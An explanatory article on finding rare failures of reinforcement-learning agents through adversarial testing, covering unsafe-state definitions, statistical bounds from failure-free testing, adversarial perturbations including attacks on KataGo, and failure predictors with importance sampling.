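# Finding unsafe states in reinforcement learning through adversarial exploration

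## Unsafe states and why ordinary testing misses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a car or moves a robot's joints, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to collect more reward. Such an agent can do very well on average and still fail badly in rare situations. Adversarial exploration deliberately searches for those situations. An adversary, which may be a search procedure or a second trained agent, creates conditions designed to make the first agent fail, so that developers find the failure before users do.

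The usual alternative is random testing, which means running the agent under random conditions and counting how often it fails. A modest number of runs gives a good estimate of average performance but can easily miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that reliably finding even one failure at random could take more runs than training the agent had taken. One of their agents, which had learned to keep a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 attempts.

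### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning models an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, including a starting state; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward function, which assigns a number to each such transition. A state describes everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. For a driving agent, it might include the car's position and speed and the shape of the road ahead. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

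A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks its next action from what it observes. Some policies always choose the same action in the same state, while others choose at random with set probabilities. An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state until the process stops, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes.

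Maximising that average can favour unsafe behaviour. Suppose a driving agent loses 1,000 points for a crash and gains one point per episode by driving faster. If driving faster adds one crash in every 10,000 episodes, the agent loses a tenth of a point per episode on average and gains one, so training will favour the faster style. A heavier penalty shifts the balance, but the agent still has to experience crashes before the penalty can affect it, and a policy that is already fairly good hardly ever crashes. Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared 50 versions of their standing agent from different points in training. Reliability did not rise steadily, and taking the last version would have been a poor way to get a dependable agent.

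### Unsafe, bad and boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) gives exact definitions for the region around a failure. The definitions apply to processes that stop on reaching terminal states, some of which are goals and some unsafe.

- An **unsafe state** is a terminal state that the safety requirement forbids, such as a collision or a fall.
- A **bad state** is a state from which every policy ends in an unsafe state with probability 1.
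- A **boundary state** is a state that is not bad, but in which at least one action has some chance of leading to a bad state.

A car travelling at speed two metres from a wall is in a bad state, since no steering or braking can now prevent the collision. At the last moment when braking would still have worked, it was in a boundary state. (Unsafe states count as bad too, trivially.)

A small example shows how the labels work. A robot on a ledge moves along a row of six cells. Cell 1 is a doorway, where the episode ends safely. Cells 2 to 4 are firm ledge. Cell 5 is a slope of loose gravel, where the robot slides down to cell 6 whatever it does. Cell 6 is the ground below and the only unsafe state. On the firm cells, the robot can try to step inward, towards the door, or outward. An inward step succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot slips and lands one cell further out. An outward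 step always moves it one cell out.

The table compares a careful policy, which always steps inward, with a faulty one, which steps outward in cell 4 and inward everywhere else.

| Cell | What is there | Label | Chance of a fall, careful policy | Chance of a fall, faulty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doorway | Goal | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Firm ledge | Neither bad nor boundary | 1/820 (0.12%) | 1/91 (1.1%) |
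| 3 | Firm ledge | Neither bad nor boundary | 1/82 (1.2%) | 10/91 (11%) |
| 4 | Firm ledge | Boundary | 91/820 (11%) | 1 |
| 5 | Gravel slope | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Ground below | Unsafe | Already fallen | Already fallen |

Let h₂, h₃ and h₄ be the careful policy's chance of an eventual fall from each firm cell. From cell 2 the robot either reaches the door or slips to cell 3, so h₂ = 0.1h₃. Similarly, h₃ = 0.9h₂ + 0.1h₄, and h₄ = 0.9h₃ + 0.1, because a slip from cell 4 lands the robot on the gravel, where a fall is certain. Solving the three equations gives the fractions in the table.

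The labels describe the environment, so they are the same for both policies. Cell 4 is a boundary state because a robot there can end up on the gravel in one move, even if it chooses the right action, because it may slip. Cell 3 is two moves from the gravel and has no label, although a robot there can still fall.

These definitions are strict, and small changes to the example can change the labels. If the robot had a one-in-a-hundred chance of scrambling back up the gravel, cell 5 would be a boundary state instead of a bad one and cell 4 would have no label, although the danger in both cells would barely change. If reaching the doorway did not end the episode and the robot could slip there too, every cell would be bad, because a fatal run of slips is certain over unlimited time. Anyone applying the definitions therefore has to decide first when an episode ends.

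Other researchers use different definitions. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies without losing their safety, calls a state "safety-critical" if at least one action there has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state. On the ledge, this definition includes cell 5, where it is already too late, but excludes cell 4, where the choice of action still matters.

Cell 4 is the most useful place to start a test. The faulty policy falls from there every time and the careful policy roughly one time in nine, so a handful of episodes is usually enough to tell them apart. Starting in cell 2 is wasteful because the faulty policy falls from there only once in 91 episodes, which gives it about a 72% chance of passing 30 tests in a row. Starting in a bad state yields no information about the agent, as Tappler and colleagues point out, because the agent will fail whatever it does.

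### What a clean test record is worth

The failure probability of a policy is the chance that the agent reaches an unsafe state in a random episode under the intended operating conditions. Uesato and colleagues write it as p = E[c(X, Z)]. X is the set of conditions a tester can control, such as the shape of a road or a robot's starting posture, distributed as they would be in use. Z is all other randomness in the agent and its surroundings, and c is 1 if the episode ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. With the same policy, the careful robot has a failure probability of 1/820 if it always starts in cell 2 and about 4% if it starts equally often in cells 2, 3 and 4.

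Now suppose that a developer runs n independent episodes and sees no failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The same formulas apply in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact one for small trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event of interest, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use 3/n as an upper bound on the risk of side effects not seen in a trial.

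A thousand clean episodes support only the claim that the failure probability is below 0.3%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean episodes. If one of n episodes fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Self-driving cars show how much testing it takes to measure rare failures. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to the research organisation RAND, and 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence. That figure is 3 divided by the death rate. The same calculation for injuries, which are reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, gives about 3.9 million miles.

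The formula also gives the chance that a flawed policy slips through. After 1/p episodes, the number it takes on average to see one failure, there is still a 37% chance of having seen none. After 2/p episodes the chance is 14%, and after 3/p it is 5%. (Uesato and colleagues put the second figure above 50%, but the limit from which they derive it, e⁻², is 14%.)

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) showed that a policy can score well and still be flawed. They used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns a point for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track, so the reward covers the safety requirement completely. They picked six decision-tree policies that averaged at least 490 of a possible 500 points over 30 episodes. Then they ran a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted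 starting state leads to a violation within 200 steps. The verifier found no proof for any of the six policies.

The verifier overestimates the set of states that the system can reach, so a policy it cannot prove safe may still be safe. But the team found episodes that went wrong for two of the six policies. For one of those two, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to violations. A tester would need to run about 25 million random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing that flaw, and a test of 1,000 episodes would catch it about once in 8,300 attempts. Whether so low a rate matters depends on how often the agent runs and how much harm a failure does. At a million episodes a day, this policy would fail about every eight days.

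The 3/n bound holds only under assumptions that are easy to violate. The episodes must be independent, come from the conditions the agent will meet in use, and all test the same policy. Retraining therefore resets the count to zero. The bound also does not apply to failure-free episodes that an adversary picked, because those are not random draws.

### Safe exploration and adversarial exploration

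In reinforcement learning, "exploration" usually means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict. Safe exploration aims to keep the agent out of unsafe states while it trains, whereas adversarial exploration deliberately searches for unsafe states so that developers can identify them and remove the behaviour that leads to them. This search normally takes place in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time.

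Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. They note that this requirement does not apply where developers can train in an accurate simulator. It matters for machines that have to learn, or continue learning, in the real world. Their method restricts the agent to combinations of state and action from which it can provably stay safe, uses the data it gathers there to improve its model of the environment, and then enlarges the permitted zone. It caused no violations in tests on classic control tasks.

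The method's progress, though, depended heavily on its initial knowledge. In one task, exact knowledge of a small neighbourhood around the resting point let the permitted zone grow to its theoretical maximum. With exact knowledge of only the resting point, exploration stopped after one round, with the zone at 0.04% of that maximum.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, while keeping within a safety budget. Training began from a cautious policy prepared in a simulator. At each step, the algorithm adds the safety cost so far in the episode to a deliberately pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the car takes the proposed action and then reverts to the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. In five runs,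 the car stayed within its budget throughout training and ended up collecting roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. The budget limits expected cost, so occasional collisions are still possible. The proof behind the method also assumes that the cautious policy is itself safe on the real car.

An agent that never visits unsafe states learns little about them. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes this problem for agents trained on trajectories that stay inside a safe set. Without examples of dangerous moves, the agent can't learn to distinguish them from safe ones, and it can overrate an action it has never tried. Lim, Jeong and Lee address this by keeping the agent close to a policy they assume is already safe.

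An adversary in a simulator gathers the data that a learner using safe exploration lacks. Uesato and colleagues regard safe exploration and adversarial testing as complementary. Safe exploration typically relies on strong knowledge of the environment or on an accurate learned model, and adversarial testing can check whether those assumptions hold. Adversarial testing needs only weak assumptions, but it offers no guarantee.

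### What the search is for

Developers use the failures they find in several ways. They can replay a recorded trajectory that ends in a fall to work out what went wrong. If they correct for the adversary's oversampling of hard cases, they can also estimate the failure probability from far fewer episodes than random testing needs, which helps them choose between agents that had no failures in random testing. They can also retrain the agent on its failures. König and colleagues traced each violation that their verifier reported back ten steps and started half of the retraining episodes from those earlier states. After two rounds, the average number of steps that they could prove safe had risen from 63.8 to at least 85.1, a level that retraining from ordinary starting states took ten rounds to reach. However, by the end the average return had dropped from 496 to 423, compared with 477 under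 ordinary retraining. Developers can also use a record of the states and actions that led to failures to build a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs.

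## What the adversary may change, and which failures count

The failures a search can find depend on what the adversary may control. The adversary needs enough control to find the failures users will meet, but not so much that it can make even a faultless agent fail. Researchers have let adversaries control five parts of an episode: the starting conditions, later disturbances, the agent's observations, the agent's actions, and the behaviour of another agent.

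### Starting conditions and disturbances

The weakest adversary can only choose where an episode begins. In CartPole, it would set the cart's position and speed and the pole's tilt, then leave the agent alone. It would look for states like the 12 that König and colleagues found among 100 million starting states. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, without training an adversary, finds difficult settings for agents in multi-agent environments.

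A stronger adversary also intervenes at every step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, list earlier training methods in which an adversary pushed a simulated robot or changed the friction it encountered. The usual model is a robust Markov decision process, in which the adversary picks the transition function from a permitted "uncertainty set", such as the range of masses a vehicle might have. On the ledge described earlier, this adversary could decide when the robot slips.

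### What the agent observes

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. They model such cases as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, (S, A, B, R, p, γ). S, A, R and p are the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. The new element is B. For each state s, B(s) is the set of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. One step then goes as follows:

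1. The environment is in state s, and the adversary picks a false state ν(s) from B(s).
2. The agent sees only ν(s) and chooses action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
3. The environment moves on from the true state, reaching s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

The adversary can change only what the agent observes, so it can do harm only through the agent's actions. When the true state is s, the adversary may show the agent any state in a set B(s), which usually contains states close to s, such as those within a sensor's error. Without such a limit, the adversary could show the agent anything, and the problem can become trivial.

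For a fixed policy π, the expected return V(s) under the worst permitted adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In words, the adversary picks the most harmful observation now, knowing that it will do the same at every later step.

Suppose the adversary in the ledge example may misreport the robot's position by one cell. The careful policy is unaffected, because it steps inward whatever it sees. The faulty policy's chance of falling from cell 2 rises from 1.1% to 10%, because as soon as the robot slips into cell 3, the adversary reports cell 4, and the robot walks outward until it is on the gravel.

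Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, after rescaling the observations to a common range. With a limit of 0.075 on the change to each number, their strongest attack reduced the average reward of a one-legged hopping robot from 3,168 to 734, while random errors within the same limit reduced it only to 2,915. On a two-legged walker, an attack guided by a learned estimate of long-term reward lowered the reward from 4,620 to 914. An attack that pushed the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice lowered it only to 4,469, so a tester who used only that attack would have judged the walker robust.

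Lost reward is not the same as lost safety, however, since a robot that merely slows down loses reward too. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, therefore give the adversary the goal of bringing about an unsafe state, and judge success by the true state instead of the observed one. Their algorithm looks for the largest perturbation limit at which it can still prove that the agent stays safe for a set number of steps. (Agents trained under a safety constraint face further attacks, aimed at the constraint itself.)

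### The actions it takes

An adversary can also change the agent's chosen action before the environment executes it. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define two versions of this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, both with the adversary's strength set by a number α between 0 and 1. In the alternative-adversarial-action version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the noisy version, the environment always executes a blend, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's.

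Suppose a car's agent chooses to steer 10 degrees left, the adversary chooses 30 degrees right, and α = 0.1. Under replacement, the car steers 10 degrees left nine times in ten and 30 degrees right once in ten. Under blending, it always steers 6 degrees left. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

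In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) used replacement against an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They replaced its actions only in states that a learned risk estimate marked as dangerous. At an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety score, which measures how much of an episode it spends acting safely, fell by about 72%.

Numbers like this are hard to interpret on their own. If an adversary overrides the careful robot on the ledge with α = 0.1, the chance of a fall from cell 2 rises from 0.12% to about 1%. With α = 0.5, it rises to 33%. No policy can do better than stepping inward every time, so the extra falls are not due to a flaw in the policy. Retraining may not help. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines an adversary that removes some of the agent's options. In the small card game Leduc, agents trained under this restriction lost more heavily than one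 that had not trained under it.

### Another agent in the scene

All the adversaries described so far intervene directly in the simulator. An adversary that controls another agent can affect the agent under test, often called the victim, only by acting in the environment they share. Gleave and colleagues point out that real pedestrians and drivers are limited in the same way. They can change what a car's camera captures by moving around, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

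The setting is a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on both players' actions. If the victim's policy stays fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of an environment with transition function T′(s, a₁) = T(s, a₁, a₂), where a₁ is the adversary's action and a₂ comes from the victim's policy. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard reinforcement learning can train it without seeing inside the victim's network.

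Gleave and colleagues tested the idea on contests between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

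To find out why, they hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games, although its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. So the runner had been falling because it could see the adversary. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to cause this, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining, by lying down and tripping the runner up.

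### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially capable, which might explain their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, the best publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits". The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

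Their first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely, so they trained another adversary against the patched program. This one builds a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attack still won 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

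In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how cyclic adversaries did after training against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same work by the research institute FAR.AI.

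| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

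The adversaries differed in how long they trained, so the higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean KataGo had become weaker. The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One adversary, trained with under 5% of the computation behind the nine-round defence, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different type of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

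KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the particular variant each adversary settled on. There are an enormous number of cyclic positions, and training gives an adversary little incentive to find another once it has one that works. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of how many other weaknesses remain.

The problem appears to have persisted. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the top programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). In conventional play a month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he had a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

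### Which failures count

KataGo's losses clearly result from a flaw in KataGo, because the adversary obeyed the rules of Go and is weak enough for amateurs to beat. Other failures are harder to judge.

We learn nothing about a policy from a crash that no policy could have avoided, like that of the car two metres from the wall. A natural way to check that a failure counts is to show that another policy could have succeeded in the same situation. The blindfolded runner does this for the humanoid contest, and the amateurs do it for Go. A 2026 benchmark of search methods uses a separate validation policy for this. One success proves that a failure was avoidable, but many failed attempts don't prove that it was unavoidable.

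The comparison can also be unfair if the comparison policy knows more than the agent did. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, a policy that knew this in advance would slow down and avoid a collision that no real driver would avoid. The comparison policy should therefore have no more information than the agent had. Even the careful robot falls from cell 4 in 11% of episodes, so a single fall from there is weak evidence of a fault, and it makes more sense to compare how often each policy falls. With false observations, there may be no best policy to compare against. Zhang and colleagues proved that, against the worst adversary, sometimes no policy is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

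The usual safeguard against perturbations that no sensor would produce is to limit the adversary by rules, such as the set B(s) or the legal moves of a game. Rules are easy to enforce but can match reality poorly. A limit of 0.075 on each number lets every error be as harmful as possible at once, at every step. The hopping robot's near-normal reward under random errors suggests that this combination is unusual. The same limit excludes a sensor that freezes, which does happen. Wang and colleagues criticise another team's attack on KataGo, developed at about the same time as theirs, because it added two stones to the board. The move history then implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and an attacker able to force KataGo's moves could simply have made it resign.

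Limits on the adversary are harder to set in driving than in Go. A car can deliberately ram another without breaking the laws of physics, but even an optimal driver may be unable to escape it. Partly for this reason, Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

The last hard case is a disturbance that is possible but extremely unlikely. If the ledge is lengthened from three firm cells to twelve, the careful robot, starting next to the door, falls about three times in a trillion episodes, or once in 870 years at a million episodes a day. An adversary that controls the slips can still make it fall every time by causing twelve slips in a row. This sequence has a non-zero probability, so requiring failures to stay inside the operating distribution doesn't exclude it. The tester has to choose a cut-off, and needs to know the distribution well at its extremes,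 where data are scarcest. A cut-off on single sequences can also hide a substantial risk, because many individually rare sequences may add up to one. Some search methods avoid a hard cut-off by rewarding the adversary for likelier disturbances, and others discourage it from causing unavoidable crashes.

### Whether unrealistic failures are still useful

Unrealistic failures take up developers' time and can lead to bad decisions. A developer who tested the two runners only against the adversary would choose the blindfolded one, which is worse against normal opponents. Retraining on such failures can also make an agent worse in normal conditions. The runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer deal with a normal blocker. Mixing in normal games helped, but the normal blocker still won 57% of them, up from 48%. Performance dropped far more when Zhang and colleagues attacked the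 hopping robot during half of its training steps. Its reward without any attack was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

Even a strange situation can expose a real error. Gleave and colleagues recommend using adversarial policies to uncover unexpected failures even where nobody intends harm. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to react less to small changes in their observations. In the humanoid task with no attack, this raised the reward from 5,271 to 6,624, which suggests that the sensitivity their attacks exploited also did some harm in ordinary conditions.

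Go offers the best evidence for this view. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the cyclic weakness before their adversary found it. No sensible opponent played that way, so a test confined to realistic games would have excluded the attack. One of the team, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other players then used it too, so publishing the failure had changed how KataGo's opponents were likely to play.

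How realistic a test must be therefore depends on its purpose. To estimate a failure probability, a tester must weight each failure by how often its conditions occur, and should include unavoidable crashes if they happen on real roads. Whether the agent could have avoided the failure matters more when the tester is looking for faults in a policy, and even a very unlikely case can then be worth investigating.

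## Predicting where a rarely failing agent will fail

Finding an agent's faults and measuring how often they cause harm both require failures to study, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues tackled both tasks by training a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions alone, how likely the agent is to fail. Their adversary controls only the starting conditions and picks them from those the agent could meet in ordinary use. Much later work either builds on this method or uses it as a baseline.

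### The failure predictor

For a given agent, let f\*(x) be the probability that an episode starting from condition x ends in failure:

f\*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1).

As before, c is 1 if the episode fails, and Z is all the randomness the tester doesn't control. The failure probability p is the average of f\*(x) over the starts that occur in use. A failure predictor f is a learned approximation of f\*.

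Uesato and colleagues built predictors for two simulated tasks. In the driving task, x is the shape of a race track, described by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the Humanoid task, x is a standing pose, and the agent fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres. They took the poses from successful runs by another trained agent, so some policy had stayed upright from each.

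It is impractical to learn f by running the finished agent from many random starts and fitting a classifier to the results, because failures are so rare. The Humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so another 300,000 episodes, more than its whole training took, would yield only about three falls. Standard methods for rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, gradually shift the sampling towards conditions that come closer to failure. They need a score that distinguishes a near miss from an easy success, but here the only result from each episode was whether the agent failed.

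### Learning from weaker agents

The agent had failed much more often while it was still learning. For every training episode, Uesato and colleagues recorded the start x, the outcome and a short description θ of the agent at that moment. The description included how far training had progressed and, for Humanoid, how much random noise training added to the agent's actions. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very frequently, and trained a network on the rest to predict failure from x and θ. Setting θ to describe the finished agent then gives the forecast f(x). Training already produces these records, so no extra episodes are needed to collect them.

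This works only if earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final version. In the simplest case, the true failure probability splits into two factors:

f\*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the start and h is the weakness of the agent. An early version that fails 100 times as often as the final one then supplies examples of difficult starts 100 times as fast. The final agent's h remains hard to learn, but an error in it multiplies every forecast by the same factor. The ranking of the starts stays the same, and so do the proportions in which a sampler picks them. A predictor can therefore be badly wrong about how often the agent fails and still be a good guide to where.

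### Finding one failure

If a tester knew f\* exactly, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single worst start. With an approximate f, the start with the highest forecast may just be the predictor's worst mistake. Uesato and colleagues therefore used a more cautious procedure:

1. Draw n starts at random from the ordinary distribution.
2. Run the agent from the one with the highest f.
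3. If the agent survives, draw n new starts and try again.

The experiments used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for Humanoid. Computing f takes far less time than running an episode, so evaluating thousands of candidates adds little to the total time.

The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure. Each entry is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets. The replay method reruns the starts from which the agent failed during training, beginning with the most recent.

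| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | No better than random | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

Replay failed in driving partly because the agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that the test allowed, and the fully trained agents handled all of those tracks. One Humanoid agent had also learned to handle every starting state on its list but still fell from others.

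The predictor reduced search time by less than it reduced the number of episodes, because the predictor itself takes time to train. Finding a Humanoid failure at random took 77 hours. With the predictor, it took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is about 61 times faster overall. For driving, the overall search was 27 times faster.

Increasing n tenfold lowered the median further, to 3 episodes for driving and 11 for Humanoid, while decreasing n tenfold raised it to 23 and 173. Relying more on the forecasts helped, which suggests that the highest ones were mostly right.

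### Estimating the failure probability

A single failure says little about how often the agent fails. Nor can a tester simply count failures among starts chosen for their difficulty, since the result would be far too high. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starts from a new distribution with density q instead of the ordinary density p_X, and counts each failure as

W = p_X(x) / q(x)

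instead of 1. If the new distribution makes a start ten times as common as it is in use, a failure from there counts for a tenth. The average of these weighted results equals p in expectation, whatever q is, provided that q gives some chance to every start from which the agent can fail. The choice of q affects only how widely the estimates scatter.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the scatter is smallest when

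q(x) is proportional to √f\*(x) · p_X(x).

Each episode contributes U = W · c, whose mean is always p, so minimising the variance of U means minimising the mean of U², which is ∫ p_X(x)² f\*(x) / q(x) dx. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is at least (∫ √f\*(x) p_X(x) dx)², and it reaches this minimum when q has the form above. A tester can sample from this distribution by drawing an ordinary start, keeping it with probability √f(x), and otherwise drawing again.

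Suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a failure chance of 0.09, and the other 99% are easy, with a failure chance of 0.0001.

| | Hard starts | Easy starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary use | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chance of failure, f\* | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| √f\* | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Share × √f\* | 0.003 | 0.0099 |
| Share under the best sampler | 23% | 77% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.043 | 1.29 |

The failure probability is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.001. The best sampler picks a hard start 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.0099), or about 23%, of the time. The variance per episode falls from 0.000998 under random testing to 0.000165, about a sixth as much. A tester would need about 16,600 episodes instead of 100,000 to get a standard error of 10% of the true value.

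In this example, sampling in proportion to f\* itself, without the square root, would give exactly the same variance as random testing. It would choose hard starts 90% of the time. Failures from easy starts would be very rare, but each would count as almost ten failures, so the estimate would jump whenever one occurred.

The same forecasts help much more when searching for one failure, because the search can ignore the easy starts that an estimate has to account for. A batch of 1,000 random candidates almost certainly includes a hard start, so the search takes about 11 episodes on average instead of 1,001.

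The experiments show the same difference. Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes each method needed before 95% of its estimates fell between one third and three times the true failure probability. The predictor reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for Humanoid. The Humanoid reduction was a factor of 34, compared with a factor of 3,100 for finding a single failure.

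The gain helped Uesato and colleagues rank their 50 versions of the Humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a developer would have had to guess which of those was most reliable. The estimator based on the predictor soon identified the weak versions and selected one more than three times as reliable. Checking this result took 160,000 random episodes for each version, or 231 days of processor time in total.

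### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. For example, early versions of a driving agent might crash on sharp bends. Later versions might learn to slow down for bends but, late in training, start drifting on long straights. The records would contain thousands of crashes on bends and hardly any on straights, so the predictor would direct testing to the bends. The uneven reliability of the 50 Humanoid versions suggests that agents can acquire new faults late in training.

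In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) found signs of this problem in an independent test. They trained agents to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead, and the predictor's quality varied widely depending on the course of training. They attributed this to policies improving unevenly, which left the earlier failures uninformative. Limiting the size of each policy update made little difference.

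When the predictor worked, though, it found crashes in far fewer episodes than random testing. In the harder of the two tasks, where the road had a patch of varying grip, random testing needed 22,252 episodes on average to find a crash and the predictor needed 36. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also fitted a statistical model to the failures recorded in training and drew new starts from it. This took only 4 episodes in the harder task, but 3,991 in the simpler one, where the predictor needed 6. Alternating between the two methods, and updating the model with crashes that the predictor found, took 5 and 3 episodes in the two tasks.

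Some of these crashes may have little to do with the agent. In the simpler task, only the car's initial speed varied, with a mean of 38 miles per hour and a standard deviation of 11. If the crashes happened at the highest speeds, a rate of one in 10,738 means the car started at about 79 miles per hour or more. A car at that speed needs 80 to 90 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes fully and immediately.

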